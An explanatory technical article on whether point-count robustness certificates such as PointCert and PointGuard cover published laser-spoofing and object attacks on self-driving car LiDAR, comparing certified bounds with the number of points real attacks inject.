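# Do point-count robustness certificates cover real attacks on driving LiDAR?

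## What does a LiDAR record, and what does a point-count certificate promise?

LiDAR (light detection and ranging) is a sensor that fires laser pulses in many directions and measures distance from the time each echo takes to return. Almost every recent robotaxi carries one. Each scan produces a set of 3D points called a point cloud. An object detector is a model that reads the whole scan and outputs labelled boxes around the cars, pedestrians and cyclists in it. Since 2015, security researchers have shown a growing number of ways for an outsider to corrupt the point cloud without touching the vehicle's computers, by firing lasers at the sensor or by placing certain surfaces and objects in front of it.

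Machine learning researchers have built point cloud classifiers with a robustness certificate, which is a proof that the classifier's answer for a given cloud stays the same as long as an attacker adds, deletes or changes no more than a stated number of points. Liu, Jia and Gong (2021) describe the certificate in *PointGuard* as the first to cover all three operations. The one in *PointCert*, by Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), holds with certainty instead of high probability. Both papers cite autonomous driving as a motivation, but a certificate helps a LiDAR in traffic only if real attacks stay within the stated number. Checking this requires knowing what one point is, how many points a car produces, and how many an attack changes.

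### From a pulse to a point

Most LiDARs today work by direct time of flight. The sensor fires a laser pulse, detects the reflected light, and converts the delay t into a range r = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and the division by two is needed because the light travels out and back. An echo from 40 m arrives after about 267 nanoseconds. A timing error of one nanosecond shifts the point by 15 cm.

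In the spinning sensors common on self-driving cars, as Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022), in *You Can't See Me*, describe them, a vertical stack of lasers turns together with a matching stack of light detectors. Each laser keeps its own vertical angle, so every firing has one direction: an azimuth θ, the angle around the sensor, and an inclination φ, the angle above or below the horizontal. That direction is a ray. Together with the range it fixes the point:

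x = r cos φ cos θ,  y = r cos φ sin θ,  z = r sin φ

Only the distance r depends on light arriving from outside. The sensor's mechanism sets the two angles, so a false echo from any laser attack can move a point nearer or farther along its ray but cannot move it sideways. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023), a measurement study of nine LiDARs by Takami Sato and colleagues, includes this limit in its attack model.

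A LiDAR scan is a grid of directions, with a distance filled in wherever an echo came back. The Waymo Open Dataset, introduced in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019), stores scans as images in which each row is a beam, each column is an azimuth step and each pixel is one return, meaning an echo that the sensor accepts and records as a point. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated attacks on the Waymo data, uses a grid of 2,651 azimuth steps by 64 beams for the roof sensor, or about 170,000 rays per scan, at ten scans a second. Waymo's vehicles also carry four smaller LiDARs, but the roof sensor provides the long-range view of the road. *CrossLiDAR* (Nguyen, Walker and colleagues, 2026) calls such multi-sensor layouts the industry standard.

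A LiDAR pulse does not always produce exactly one point. A pulse aimed at open sky produces no echo. A pulse that clips the edge of a car and then hits the wall behind it produces two, and the sensor needs a rule for choosing which to record. The commercial spinning sensors that Cao and colleagues tabulate keep only the strongest echo by default, though all of them can also report two. The Waymo data include two echoes per pulse. Sun and colleagues describe these as the first two, while *Multi-Space Alignments Towards Universal LiDAR Segmentation* (2024) describes them as the two strongest.

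The sensor or the driving software also discards echoes from very close range, because a flight time of a few nanoseconds is hard to tell from a calibration error. Cao and colleagues list cut-offs from zero to two metres, depending on the sensor and the software package. This filter runs after the sensor has chosen which echo to keep. If the strongest echo on a ray is a very near one, the sensor keeps it, the filter discards it, and the ray produces no point, even if a car is in its path.

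### How many rays land on a car

Two neighbouring rays that diverge by a small angle Δ, in radians, are dΔ metres apart at distance d. A flat surface of width w and height h that faces the sensor therefore catches about

N ≈ (w / dΔθ)(h / dΔφ)

rays, where Δθ is the azimuth step and Δφ the vertical spacing between beams. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) uses the same product, a vertical count times a horizontal count, for a rectangle directly facing a LiDAR.

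As an example, we can use the rear of a car, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high, on the Waymo grid. The azimuth step is 0.1358°, or 0.00237 radians. The roof sensor's vertical field runs from −17.6° to +2.4°. If its 64 beams were spread evenly over those 20°, they would be about 0.317° apart, or 0.00554 radians.

| Distance | Rays across | Rays up | Estimated N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 75.9 | 27.1 | about 2,060 |
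| 20 m | 38.0 | 13.5 | about 510 |
| 40 m | 19.0 | 6.8 | about 130 |

Both factors have d in the denominator, so the count falls with the square of distance. At four times the distance, a sixteenth as many rays hit the car. Near 75 m, where the Waymo data end, the formula gives a count of about 37.

The weak assumption is that the beams are evenly spaced. *Multi-Space Alignments Towards Universal LiDAR Segmentation* describes the beam angles of Waymo's roof sensor as non-uniform, and uneven spacing can greatly change how many beams hit a car. In *MR-LiDAR*, Cui, Cao and colleagues (2026) calculated how many beams of an 80-beam roadside sensor cross a car. Evenly spaced beams, at almost the same average spacing as Waymo's, would put 14 on the car at 20 m, 7 at 40 m and 4 at 80 m, which agrees well with the formula. The actual roadside sensor concentrates its beams at the angles where road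 users are, and puts 43, 21 and 10 on the same car. If Waymo's beams were as unevenly spaced, the car at 40 m would be hit by closer to 400 rays than 130. In both layouts, the beam count roughly halves when the distance doubles.

Other effects make the real count lower than the formula's estimate. Some pulses pass through the rear window, some don't return from dark or shiny paint, and other traffic hides part of the car. For a believable car close ahead, Sato and colleagues cite a round figure from earlier papers of 2,000 points over 15° of azimuth. A car fills 15° at about 7 m, where the formula gives some 4,400 rays. So the estimate is good to within a factor of two or three, which is close enough to distinguish an attack that changes 20 points from one that changes 2,000.

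LiDAR records fewer points on an object as distance increases, which matters for the comparison with certificates. Cui and colleagues dropped every frame with fewer than 40 points on the target because their annotators could not determine its position and orientation from so few. A 16-beam sensor reached this limit at roughly 20 m from a passenger car, while a 128-beam sensor still recorded more than 40 points beyond 80 m. A bicycle at 20 m returned about as many points as a car at 40 m. According to *3D Object Detection From LiDAR Data Using Distance Dependent Feature Extraction* (2020), a car 43 m away in the KITTI driving dataset is barely distinguishable. An attacker who wants to erase a distant car may have to deal with about a hundred points, compared with thousands for a car just ahead.

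### Counting changed points

Let P be the point cloud that the sensor would have recorded without the attack, and P′ the cloud that it did record. Both certificate papers measure the gap between them by the perturbation size, the smallest number of added, deleted or modified points that turns P into P′:

d(P,P′) = max(|P|,|P′|) − |P∩P′|

The bars denote the number of points in a set, and P∩P′ is the set of points in both clouds. A cloud of five points, P = {p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄, p₅}, is enough to show how the formula works.

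| Change to P | Points in P′ | Points shared | Perturbation size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add p₆ and p₇ | 7 | 5 | 7 − 5 = 2 |
| Delete p₅ | 4 | 4 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| Move p₅ somewhere else | 5 | 4 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| Delete p₄ and p₅, add p₆ | 4 | 3 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Shift all five by 1 cm | 5 | 0 | 5 − 0 = 5 |

The fourth row looks odd at first, since three things happen and the size is two. The reason is that deleting one point and adding another amounts to modifying a point, and the formula takes the cheapest description. There is a general rule behind this. Suppose that D points of P vanish and A new ones appear. Then the clouds share |P| − D points, P′ has |P| − D + A points, and the formula reduces to

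d(P,P′) = max(A, D)

So the perturbation size is the larger of the two tallies, never their sum.

The last row shows that the formula ignores how far a point moves. A shift of one centimetre counts the same as a shift of thirty metres, and where a point also carries an intensity value, changing the intensity alone makes it a different point. P must therefore be the cloud from the same scan without the attack. Two successive scans of a parked car differ slightly in nearly every coordinate, so comparing them would give a perturbation size close to that of the whole cloud, even without an attack.

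### What a certificate proves

A classifier g takes a point cloud and returns one label, such as "car". Its certified perturbation size for a point cloud P, written t(P), is the largest number for which a proof shows that g(P′) = g(P) for every P′ with d(P,P′) ≤ t(P). The guarantee therefore holds even if the attacker has full knowledge of the classifier and places added points anywhere in space, including where no LiDAR could record one. If the attacker changes more than t(P) points, the proof no longer applies, and the label may or may not change.

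A certified perturbation size applies to a single cloud. The sensor delivers another cloud a tenth of a second later, with its own certified perturbation size, possibly zero. A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the label is correct, since a classifier can mislabel a van as a car and provably keep that label under every perturbation up to the certified size. Certified accuracy at t accounts for such errors by measuring the share of test clouds that the classifier labels correctly and whose certified perturbation size is at least t. If a classifier labels nine of ten test clouds correctly, and six of those nine have a certified perturbation size of 20 or more, its certified accuracy at 20 is 60%.

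Surviving known attacks is much weaker evidence of robustness than a certificate. A tester can run the best published attack with a budget of t points and report how many clouds still get the right label. Zhang, Jia and colleagues call this empirical accuracy an upper bound on the accuracy that the classifier can hold, because a better attack with the same budget may exist. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, because the proof also covers attacks that nobody has thought of. The distinction matters because defences without proofs have been broken. DUP-Net removes outlying points before it classifies a cloud, but Liu and colleagues cite a later attack that succeeded at high rates in spite of it. Other defences train the classifier on attacked clouds, and *PointCert* reports that attacks designed with these defences in mind reached a success rate of 100%.

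The definition also limits how large a certificate can be, whatever the proof method. Changing every point of P can produce any cloud of the same size or smaller, so all such clouds lie within a perturbation size of |P|. A certified perturbation size of |P| would force the classifier to give them all the same label, whether they came from cars, pedestrians or hedges. A useful classifier can therefore never certify as many changes as the cloud has points. The certified size must be below about 130 for the car at 40 m, which returns about 130 rays, and below about 37 for the same car at 75 m.

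### From physical events to added, deleted and modified points

An attacker on the road manipulates light, which can alter the point cloud only by changing what the LiDAR records for at least one ray. Rays therefore connect the attack to the certificate, which is defined over sets of points.

| Event on one ray | Before | After | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor accepts a false return where the pulse hit nothing | no point | one point | addition |
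| The sensor loses a real return | one point | no point | deletion |
| A false return takes the place of a real one | one point | one point at another distance | modification |
| A false return arrives, but the sensor keeps the real one | one point | the same point | none |
| A sensor that records two returns keeps both | one point | two points | addition |

Which row applies can depend on the sensor. The simulation in *ATLAS* keeps the nearest return on each ray, so it drops a false point that lies behind a real one. A false point in front hides the real return behind it, except in 1% of cases, where the real return is kept as a second echo. A sensor that keeps only the strongest echo would give different results in some of these cases.

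Whether a change counts as a modification, an addition or a deletion also depends on which point cloud is being counted. Suppose an attacker moves 60 of the 130 returns from the car at 40 m into empty air closer to the sensor. These are 60 modifications in the cloud of the whole scan, but 60 deletions in the cloud of the car alone. Likewise, if an attacker creates a phantom car by moving returns from a wall, those are modifications in the scan and additions in the patch of road where the phantom appears. The perturbation size in the first example is 60 for both clouds, but the type of change still matters because *PointCert* tolerates twice as many additions or deletions as modifications at the same certified accuracy.

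*Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024), a survey of 19 physical attacks on driving LiDAR, sorts them into spoofing, reflective objects and adversarial objects. In an injection attack, one kind of laser spoofing, the attacker's laser makes an absent object appear. Published attacks inject from ten to many thousands of false points, and in a chosen-pattern injection the attacker also decides where each one goes. In a removal attack, the other kind, the laser makes a real object disappear because the sensor loses the object's returns or records them at the wrong distance. Mirrors and absorbent surfaces work without an attacker's laser. They deflect or absorb the sensor's own pulse, leaving a LiDAR shadow (a region without returns) or, with a mirror, points at false distances. An adversarial object has a shape or placement that makes the detector err. Its returns are genuine, but rays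 that used to end on the road or the car behind now end on the object, and each such change is a modification.

A threat model is the set of changes an attacker is assumed able to make. The one behind point-count certificates lets the attacker put a point anywhere, which gives far more freedom than a physical attack has, because a laser can only move points along rays and an object can only intercept the rays that meet it. The positions of the points therefore cannot put a physical attack on the classifier's input outside a certificate. An attack falls outside if it changes too many points or uses an operation that the proof doesn't cover.

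## How many changed points do existing certificates cover?

The published certificates cover tens of changed points, in some cases a hundred or more, in clouds of thousands. PointCert guarantees the correct label for 79% of its test objects when an attacker changes any 50 of an object's 10,000 points. The older PointGuard guarantees it for 69.7% of objects when the attacker modifies 30 of 2,048 points. Both systems classify many small parts of a cloud separately and choose the label by vote, so a few changed points can change only a few votes. The number of changed points that a certificate covers follows from the winning label's lead and the number of votes that one changed point can affect.

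### How PointCert splits a cloud and counts votes

PointCert can use any existing point cloud classifier as its base classifier f. It divides the cloud into m groups with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns text into a large, random-looking number. Zhang and colleagues describe the procedure in three steps.

1. Write each point's coordinates as a string of text, compute the hash of that string, and divide it by m. The remainder is the number of the point's group.
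2. Run f on every group that contains at least one point, as if the group were a complete object. Empty groups cast no vote.
3. Count the votes. M_l is the number of groups that f labels l, and the label with the most votes wins. A fixed order of the labels decides ties.

With 10,000 points and 400 groups, each group has about 25 points. Zhang and colleagues assign points to groups with MD5, a standard cryptographic hash, because it spreads them evenly. A simpler rule based on the average of a point's coordinates gave less even groups and lower certified accuracy, since f tends to misclassify groups with too few points.

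A point's group depends only on a hash of its own coordinates, so adding or deleting a point changes only that point's group. Modifying a point can change two groups, because the hash of its new coordinates may put it in a different one. An attacker who knows the hash function can choose which group an added point joins by trying slightly different coordinates, but the point still joins only one group.

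### From the lead to a certified size

Let y be the winning label and τ the number of groups that one changed point can affect. That makes τ = 1 if the attacker only adds points or only deletes them, and τ = 2 for modifications or any mixture of operations. An attacker who changes t points affects at most τt groups. In the worst case, every affected group had voted for y and now votes for the same rival label l. The winner loses τt votes and the rival gains τt, so y still wins if

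M_y − τt ≥ M_l + τt + 1[y>l]  for every label l other than y.

The term 1[y>l] handles ties. It equals 1 if l comes before y in the fixed order, in which case y needs one extra vote, and 0 otherwise. Solving for t and rounding down to a whole number gives the certified perturbation size:

t = ⌊(M_y − max(M_l + 1[y>l])) / 2τ⌋

The maximum runs over all labels other than y. The denominator has a 2 because each flipped vote shrinks the lead by two.

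Suppose that 320 of 400 groups vote "car", 40 vote "van", the other 40 are spread over other labels, and "car" wins ties. "Car" leads by 280 votes. Each added point can flip one vote from "car" to "van", which reduces the lead by two, so the certificate covers 280/2 = 140 additions. After 140 such flips, both labels have 180 votes and the tie goes to "car", but one more addition could change the answer. Each modified point can flip two votes, so the certificate covers 280/4 = 70 modifications. If "van" won ties instead, the certificate would cover 139 additions or 69 modifications.

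Zhang and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight. For any cloud and hash function, they construct a base classifier for which an attack with t + 1 changes alters the label. A different analysis of the same vote therefore can't raise the bound unless it assumes something about how the base classifier behaves.

The argument above also covers some mixed attacks that the theorem as stated doesn't, which matters for attacks that mostly add points and hide only a few real ones. An attack that adds A points and deletes D affects at most A + D groups, so the prediction stays the same whenever A + D is no more than half the lead. In the example, 120 additions and 20 deletions affect at most 140 groups, so "car" still wins. The theorem doesn't cover this case because the attack's perturbation size is the larger of the two counts, 120, which exceeds the certified size of 70 for mixtures.

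### The ceiling set by the number of groups

PointCert certifies the most changes when the vote is unanimous. With m = 400, the lead is then 400, and PointCert certifies at most 200 additions or deletions (2% of a 10,000-point cloud) or 100 modifications (1%). If the label can lose a tie, the limits are 199 and 99. A better base classifier cannot raise these limits.

Using more groups can extend a certificate to more changed points, but it leaves fewer points in each group. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of groups, m, and found that a larger m keeps some certified accuracy at higher perturbation sizes but lowers accuracy when there is no attack. If groups have s points on average, a unanimous vote covers added points equal to at most 1/(2s) of the cloud and modified points equal to at most 1/(4s). To cover additions of 10% of the cloud, groups could therefore have an average of at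 most five points.

Some laser attacks inject thousands of points, but no choice of m can certify more than 6,000 additions to a 10,000-point cloud. The winning class would need to lead by over 12,000 votes, which requires over 12,000 non-empty groups. Ten thousand points can fill at most 10,000. With m = 12,000, a uniform hash would leave about 5,200 groups empty, and about nine in ten of the rest would hold only one or two points. Even if the base classifier could recognise a car from so few points, a unanimous vote of the roughly 6,800 occupied groups would certify only about 3,400 additions.

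### PointGuard's random subsamples

PointGuard, by Liu and colleagues, uses random groups instead of fixed ones. It draws k points at random from a cloud of n, classifies this subsample, and repeats this many times. The most common label becomes the cloud's label. Unlike PointCert's groups, the subsamples overlap, so one added point could appear in any of them, but it probably appears in few and so can change few votes.

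The certificate depends on the share of all possible subsamples that would vote for each label. There are too many to classify, so PointGuard draws N = 10,000 of them and computes a lower bound p_y on the winner's share and an upper bound p_e on the runner-up's. With the paper's setting α = 0.0001, all these bounds hold simultaneously with at least 99.99% probability. PointGuard abstains if p_y isn't above p_e.

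For r modified points, the label is certified if

C(n − r, k) / C(n, k) > 1 − (p_y − p_e)/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k points out of n. The left side is the share of subsamples that contain no modified point, and is close to (1 − r/n)^k. If the vote is unanimous, this share has to be above one half. The reason is simple: the attacker might control the label of every subsample that contains a modified point, and with half of them could force a tie.

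Additions follow nearly the same rule, since the subsamples without an added point must stay in the majority. Deletions are much easier to survive, because every subsample PointGuard can draw after a deletion was already possible before the attack. The attacker can't create misleading subsamples, only raise the share of those that already had a wrong label. If every possible subsample gave the same label, no deletion could change the result until fewer than k points remained. In practice, 10,000 unanimous draws prove only that the winning label's share is at least about 99.87%. The formula for deletions then requires about 0.26% of the original subsamples to survive, which allows about 630 deletions when n = 2,048 and k = 16.

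PointGuard's guarantee is probabilistic, and an error probability of 0.0001 allows one wrong certificate in 10,000 on average. A LiDAR that makes ten scans a second records 10,000 point clouds of a car ahead in under 17 minutes. A wrong certificate is harmful only if an attacker finds and exploits it. PointCert's certificates have no such error probability. Zhang and colleagues tried to remove PointGuard's randomness by fixing the seed of its random number generator, but certified accuracy was low because in the worst case one added point can enter every subsample.

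### What the experiments found

Both papers use ModelNet40, a dataset of 12,311 computer-designed 3D objects in 40 categories, with 9,843 objects for training and 2,468 for testing. On this dataset, both use PointNet, an early neural network for point clouds. They also train the base classifier on the small parts it will have to label, which greatly improves the results.

Zhang and colleagues kept 10,000 points per object. Without a defence, adding or modifying a single point lowered accuracy substantially. With m = 400, PointCert reached a certified accuracy of 79% at 50 arbitrarily perturbed points. By the formula, the correct label therefore led by at least 200 of the 400 votes in 79% of the test clouds, or about 1,950 clouds. The same lead certifies 100 additions or 100 deletions, so the 79% also applies to those attacks. Classifying one cloud took less than 0.51 seconds, which is still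 several times longer than the interval between two LiDAR scans.

In the same test, PointGuard and randomized smoothing both had a certified accuracy of 0%. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to every coordinate, classifies many noisy copies, and takes a vote. Its certificate limits the total distance that points may move, so comparing it with certificates that count points requires a conversion. A point can move by up to 2√3, or about 3.46, within the ModelNet40 space, so covering 50 points that can go anywhere requires a certified distance of √50 × 3.46 ≈ 24.5. The noise in the test had a standard deviation of 0.25. Randomized smoothing is built for many small shifts, so it has little chance when the attacker can move each point across the whole space.

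PointGuard's own results look much better. Liu and colleagues used 2,048 points per object and k = 16, and report a certified accuracy of 69.7% at 30 modified points. An undefended PointNet scored 0% under an actual attack of that size. For deletions, PointGuard's certified accuracy was 73.4% at 50 points, 64.3% at 100 and 53.5% at 150. DUP-Net, the outlier filter without a proof, scored 76.1%, 67.7% and 57.7% against one deletion attack at the same sizes. PointGuard's guaranteed accuracy against every possible deletion attack was only about three to four percentage points below DUP-Net's accuracy against that one.

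### Why PointGuard scores 0% in one paper and 69.7% in the other

The difference comes mostly from k, the number of points in each subsample. Certified defences trade accuracy without an attack for robustness, so Zhang and colleagues set PointGuard's k to 256 to compare the defences at similar levels of that accuracy. A subsample of 256 points is easier to classify than one of 16, but it is also far more likely to include a changed point.

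With k = 256 and n = 10,000, only about 27% of subsamples contain none of 50 modified points. The formula requires more than half, so the certified accuracy at 50 modified points had to be 0% for any classifier. With these values, PointGuard can certify at most 26 modified points, even if the vote is unanimous. In PointGuard's own test, with k = 16, n = 2,048 and 30 modified points, about 79% of subsamples contain no modified point, and the limit for a unanimous vote is 86.

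With k = 16, PointGuard could certify up to about 420 modifications in a 10,000-point cloud, roughly four times PointCert's ceiling of 100, so the 0% doesn't show that it fails on large clouds. Zhang and colleagues confirm that PointGuard tolerates more changed points when k is very small, but find that its accuracy without an attack is then much lower than PointCert's. They attribute the loss to the sampling PointGuard needs to estimate its probability bounds. PointCert therefore covers more changes at high accuracy, while PointGuard can cover a larger share of the cloud if the user accepts more mistakes and abstentions on unattacked objects.

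Despite the large figure of 420, PointGuard doesn't cover attacks with thousands of added points either. To certify 6,000 additions to a 10,000-point cloud, each subsample would have to be a single point. Two points would be too many, because the chance that both are genuine would be (10,000/16,000)², or about 39%, which is below one half.

### Certificates from 2024 to 2026

No later certificate for 3D object classification appears to cover a larger number of arbitrarily changed points. *Point-Selection Fine-Tuning Framework for Robust Point Cloud Classification* (2026) still cites PointGuard as its example of certified robustness for 3D classification. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025) names PointGuard and PointCert as the voting methods that tolerate a limited number of corrupted points.

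Recent work has mostly moved to other threat models. Zhou and colleagues' own certificate and the one in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) cover attacks that move points a limited distance. *COMMIT* certifies multi-sensor driving systems, but against transformations such as rotation and shifting. None of these certificates covers an attacker who can place even one point anywhere.

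*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) is the recent work closest to a point-count certificate. It certifies a system that marks the drivable road from a camera image and a LiDAR depth image, and its guarantee holds up to a set number of changed pixels in each. Like PointGuard, it repeatedly runs the model on random subsets, here of pixels from each image, and takes a vote for every pixel of the output. The tests used KITTI Road, a driving dataset, with images of 375 × 1,242 pixels.

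*MMCert* keeps 1,000 of 465,750 depth pixels in each random subset. At that setting, its formula can certify at most about 320 changed depth pixels, if the camera image is unchanged and the vote is unanimous. That is more than PointCert's 100 modifications but only 0.07% of the depth image. The actual limit is lower because the experiments drew only 100 random subsets, which weakens what they can prove about each vote. *MMCert* also labels road surface, not objects, so it can't replace a certificate for a car or a pedestrian.

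### A yardstick for real attacks

Comparing these certificates with attacks on the road is easier with both the published result and the maximum that the same settings could certify. The percentages in brackets are shares of the original point cloud.

| System and cloud | Change | Published certified accuracy | Limit for a unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCert, 10,000 points, m = 400 | modifications or a mixture | 79% at 50 (0.5%) | 100 (1%) |
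| PointCert, 10,000 points, m = 400 | additions only or deletions only | 79% at 100 (1%), from the formula | 200 (2%) |
| PointGuard, 2,048 points, k = 16 | modifications | 69.7% at 30 (1.5%) | 86 (4.2%) |
| PointGuard, 2,048 points, k = 16 | additions | no single figure in the text | 90 (4.4%) |
| PointGuard, 2,048 points, k = 16 | deletions | 53.5% at 150 (7.3%) | about 630 (31%) |

The certificate does not cover any object against an attack above the limit. Below the limit, coverage depends on how clearly the votes from an object's parts favor one label. As a rough rule, neither system at its published settings covers attacks that add or modify more than 5% of an object's points, or delete more than about a third.

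The share matters because a real car rarely returns 10,000 points. To cover 200 added points, PointCert needs 400 groups of about 25 points each, and a distant car returns too few points to fill them. The next table applies both methods to the car from the earlier estimate. It keeps PointCert's 25 points per group and PointGuard's k = 16, and again assumes a unanimous vote.

| Distance | Points on the car | PointCert: additions or deletions | PointCert: modifications | PointGuard: additions or modifications | PointGuard: deletions |
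|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | about 2,060 | 41 | 20 | about 90 | about 640 |
| 20 m | about 510 | 10 | 5 | about 20 | about 155 |
| 40 m | about 130 | 2 | 1 | 5 | about 40 |
| 75 m | about 37 | 0 | 0 | 1 | about 8 |

These limits are optimistic. Nobody has shown that a base classifier can label LiDAR cars unanimously from 16 or 25 points, and ModelNet40 objects have points on all sides, whereas LiDAR captures only the sides facing the sensor. The 1.5% modification rate in PointGuard's published result amounts to about two points on a car at 40 m.

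The high tolerance for deletions also has a practical limit. Zhang and colleagues ran attacks that deleted thousands of points and found that PointGuard stayed more accurate than PointCert, because PointGuard's subsamples always have k points while PointCert's groups shrink. They measured this result, which goes well beyond what either certificate proves. PointGuard also needs at least k points to remain, and an attacker who removes a whole car leaves fewer than that.

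## How many false points can a laser inject, and where can they be placed?

The number of false points a laser can inject depends on the LiDAR. In the largest comparison so far, the maximum ranged from 28 points on one sensor to 19,182 on another. Choosing where each false point appears is harder, and researchers have shown it only on older sensors that fire on a predictable schedule. A certificate covers any attack that injects no more than the certified number of points, wherever they appear. For larger attacks, placement largely determines whether a false car appears.

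### How a false echo gets its distance

A LiDAR detects incoming light for a short time after each pulse and calculates distance from the delay t, even if the light comes from another source. An attacker who wants to choose a false point's distance therefore has to control t.

The first LiDAR spoofing attack, from 2015, used a relay. The attacker's device receives the LiDAR's pulse and sends one back after a delay δ. If the device is D metres away, the false echo arrives after 2D/c + δ seconds, and the sensor records a distance of D + cδ/2. The false point appears in the same direction as the device, and because the delay can't be negative, it can't appear between the device and the car. According to *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, this attack injected 200 points.

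Synchronized spoofing, which dates from 2017, removes this limit by predicting when the LiDAR will fire. If an attacker 10 m away wants a false point at 5 m, the attacker's pulse must arrive about 33 nanoseconds after the LiDAR fires. The pulse takes about that long to travel 10 m, so the attacker must fire at the same moment as the LiDAR, before the LiDAR's pulse reaches the spoofing device. This works only if the sensor repeats a fixed firing sequence, so that the attacker can observe one pulse and calculate when later ones will leave.

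Because the sensor fires its rays in a fixed sequence, the attacker can also choose which ray a false point lies on by timing the laser pulse. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) models small timing changes as moving the point nearer or farther, and larger ones as moving it to another beam or azimuth. The point must still lie on one of the sensor's rays, so *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* searches for harmful patterns only at such positions.

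Unsynchronized spoofing doesn't require knowing the LiDAR's firing schedule. The device sends pulses so rapidly that some arrive during the detection window of almost any ray in the affected area. Their arrival times are random relative to the LiDAR's own pulses, so the false points scatter along the rays. The attack can change a very large number of points, but it can't arrange them into a chosen shape, such as a car.

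### From ten points to several thousand

Most published counts come from one sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16, a spinning LiDAR with 16 beams. The synchronized attack of 2017 produced at most 10 false points in a single horizontal line. In 2019, Cao and colleagues extended it to all 16 beams over 8° of azimuth. They could inject about 100 points, but only about 60 reliably, because the attacker's light weakens towards the edge of the area it covers.

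A year later, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, injected 200 points over 10°. Later papers on attacks and defences adopted 200 points as their standard assumption about an attacker's capability. That assumption was out of date by 2022, when *You Can't See Me* reported moving about 4,000 points. Jin, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *PLA-LiDAR*, injected up to 4,200, and the nine-LiDAR study that followed reached between 6,131 and 7,950.

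| Year | Work | Most false points | Azimuth covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | First synchronized attack | 10 | a single line |
| 2019 | Cao and colleagues | about 100, of which 60 reliable | 8° |
| 2020 | Sun and colleagues | 200 | 10° |
| 2022 | *You Can't See Me* | about 4,000 | not compared here |
| 2023 | *PLA-LiDAR* | 4,200 | not compared here |
| 2024 | *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* | 6,131 to 7,950 | 82° to 102° |

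The growth came mostly from covering a wider angle. In one indoor test in the nine-LiDAR study, the attack changed 98.5% of the points across 82.7° of azimuth. If the VLP-16 takes a step of 0.2°, that angle contains about 413 steps, or about 6,600 rays across its 16 beams, which is close to the 6,523 false points the study counted. An attack this strong already changes nearly every ray it reaches, so a higher count requires a wider angle or a sensor with more rays.

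The VLP-16's azimuth step varies between 0.1° and 0.4°, depending on how fast the sensor spins, so the same attack over the same angle could produce four times as many false points at the slowest speed as at the fastest. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PhantomLiDAR*, consider counts comparable only for the same sensor at the same rotation speed. Differences in rotation speed may explain some of the growth in the table, but could hardly explain the growth from 10 points to thousands.

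Outdoor results also differ between teams. *You Can't See Me* reports injecting up to 4,000 points indoors but only 1,000 to 1,800 outdoors, and attributes the drop to daylight. The nine-LiDAR study injected more points outdoors than indoors, including 6,514 at 10 m in daylight, and attributes this to fewer real reflections competing with the attacker's light. Its researchers suspect that the earlier device's beam spread too much over distance.

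### Nine LiDARs under the same attack

Before *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, nearly all of this research used the VLP-16, a 2016 design. The study tested nine sensors: three first-generation Velodyne models and six newer ones from 2019 to 2021. They include spinning sensors, sensors that steer the laser with a tiny mirror, and one that illuminates a wide area with each flash. Their maximum ranges run from 9 to 300 m.

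The researchers ran the attack indoors, with a wall 5 m away. They counted every point above a brightness threshold as false, because laser light aimed straight at the sensor is much brighter than light reflected from a wall. They estimate that this method misses about 4% of the changed points. They used synchronized spoofing where it worked, and otherwise fired unsynchronized pulses at whatever rate produced the most false points. The paper compares injection counts for seven of the nine sensors.

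| Sensor | Relevant feature | False points | Share of points in the affected angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | none | 6,523 | 98.5% |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | fires two lasers at once | 9,711 | 82.9% |
| Livox Horizon | timing randomization | 19,182 | 79.9% |
| Robosense Helios | timing randomization | 3,203 | 19.4% |
| Intel L515 | timing randomization | 321 | 0.1% |
| Hesai XT32 | pulse fingerprinting | 113 | 2.1% |
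| Ouster OS1-32 | timing randomization, fires 32 lasers at once | 28 | 43.8% |

Some of the low counts have causes other than good security. The OS1-32 works at 865 nm, while the attack laser, like most driving LiDARs, works at 905 nm. The team couldn't obtain a sufficiently powerful 865 nm laser, so the 28 points are little evidence of what a better-equipped attacker could do. The L515 has a range of only 9 m, so it would be of little use for seeing traffic. The Helios has a vertical field of view of 70°, and the attack reached only the middle of it. Cars and pedestrians appear there, so the average of 19.4% understates how badly the attack could affect them.

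### Why most sensors prevent chosen patterns

Earlier injection attacks assumed that the attacker could place every false point in a pattern prepared in advance. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* demonstrates this on the VLP-16 with false points in the shapes of a car, a pedestrian and text. None of the other six sensors in the table allowed it.

Simultaneous firing limits where an attacker can place false points on the VLP-32c. The sensor fires two lasers at once and detects returns on two rays. The attacker's beam is wide enough to reach both detectors, so one false pulse creates two points at the same distance. The attacker can change that distance but can't set it separately for each point. The OS1-32 fires 32 lasers at once, so all 32 points in a vertical line move together. Simultaneous firing doesn't reduce the number of false points, and may increase it, since each false pulse changes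 several rays.

Timing randomization makes the firing times unpredictable. Manufacturers introduced it to stop LiDARs on neighbouring cars from interfering with each other. If the LiDAR fires 20 nanoseconds later than the attacker predicted, the false point appears 3 m closer than planned. When each firing has a different error, the points of a false car spread out along their rays. The count can still be very high. It reached 19,182 on the Horizon, and the point cloud in that test no longer contained any recognisable shape from the room.

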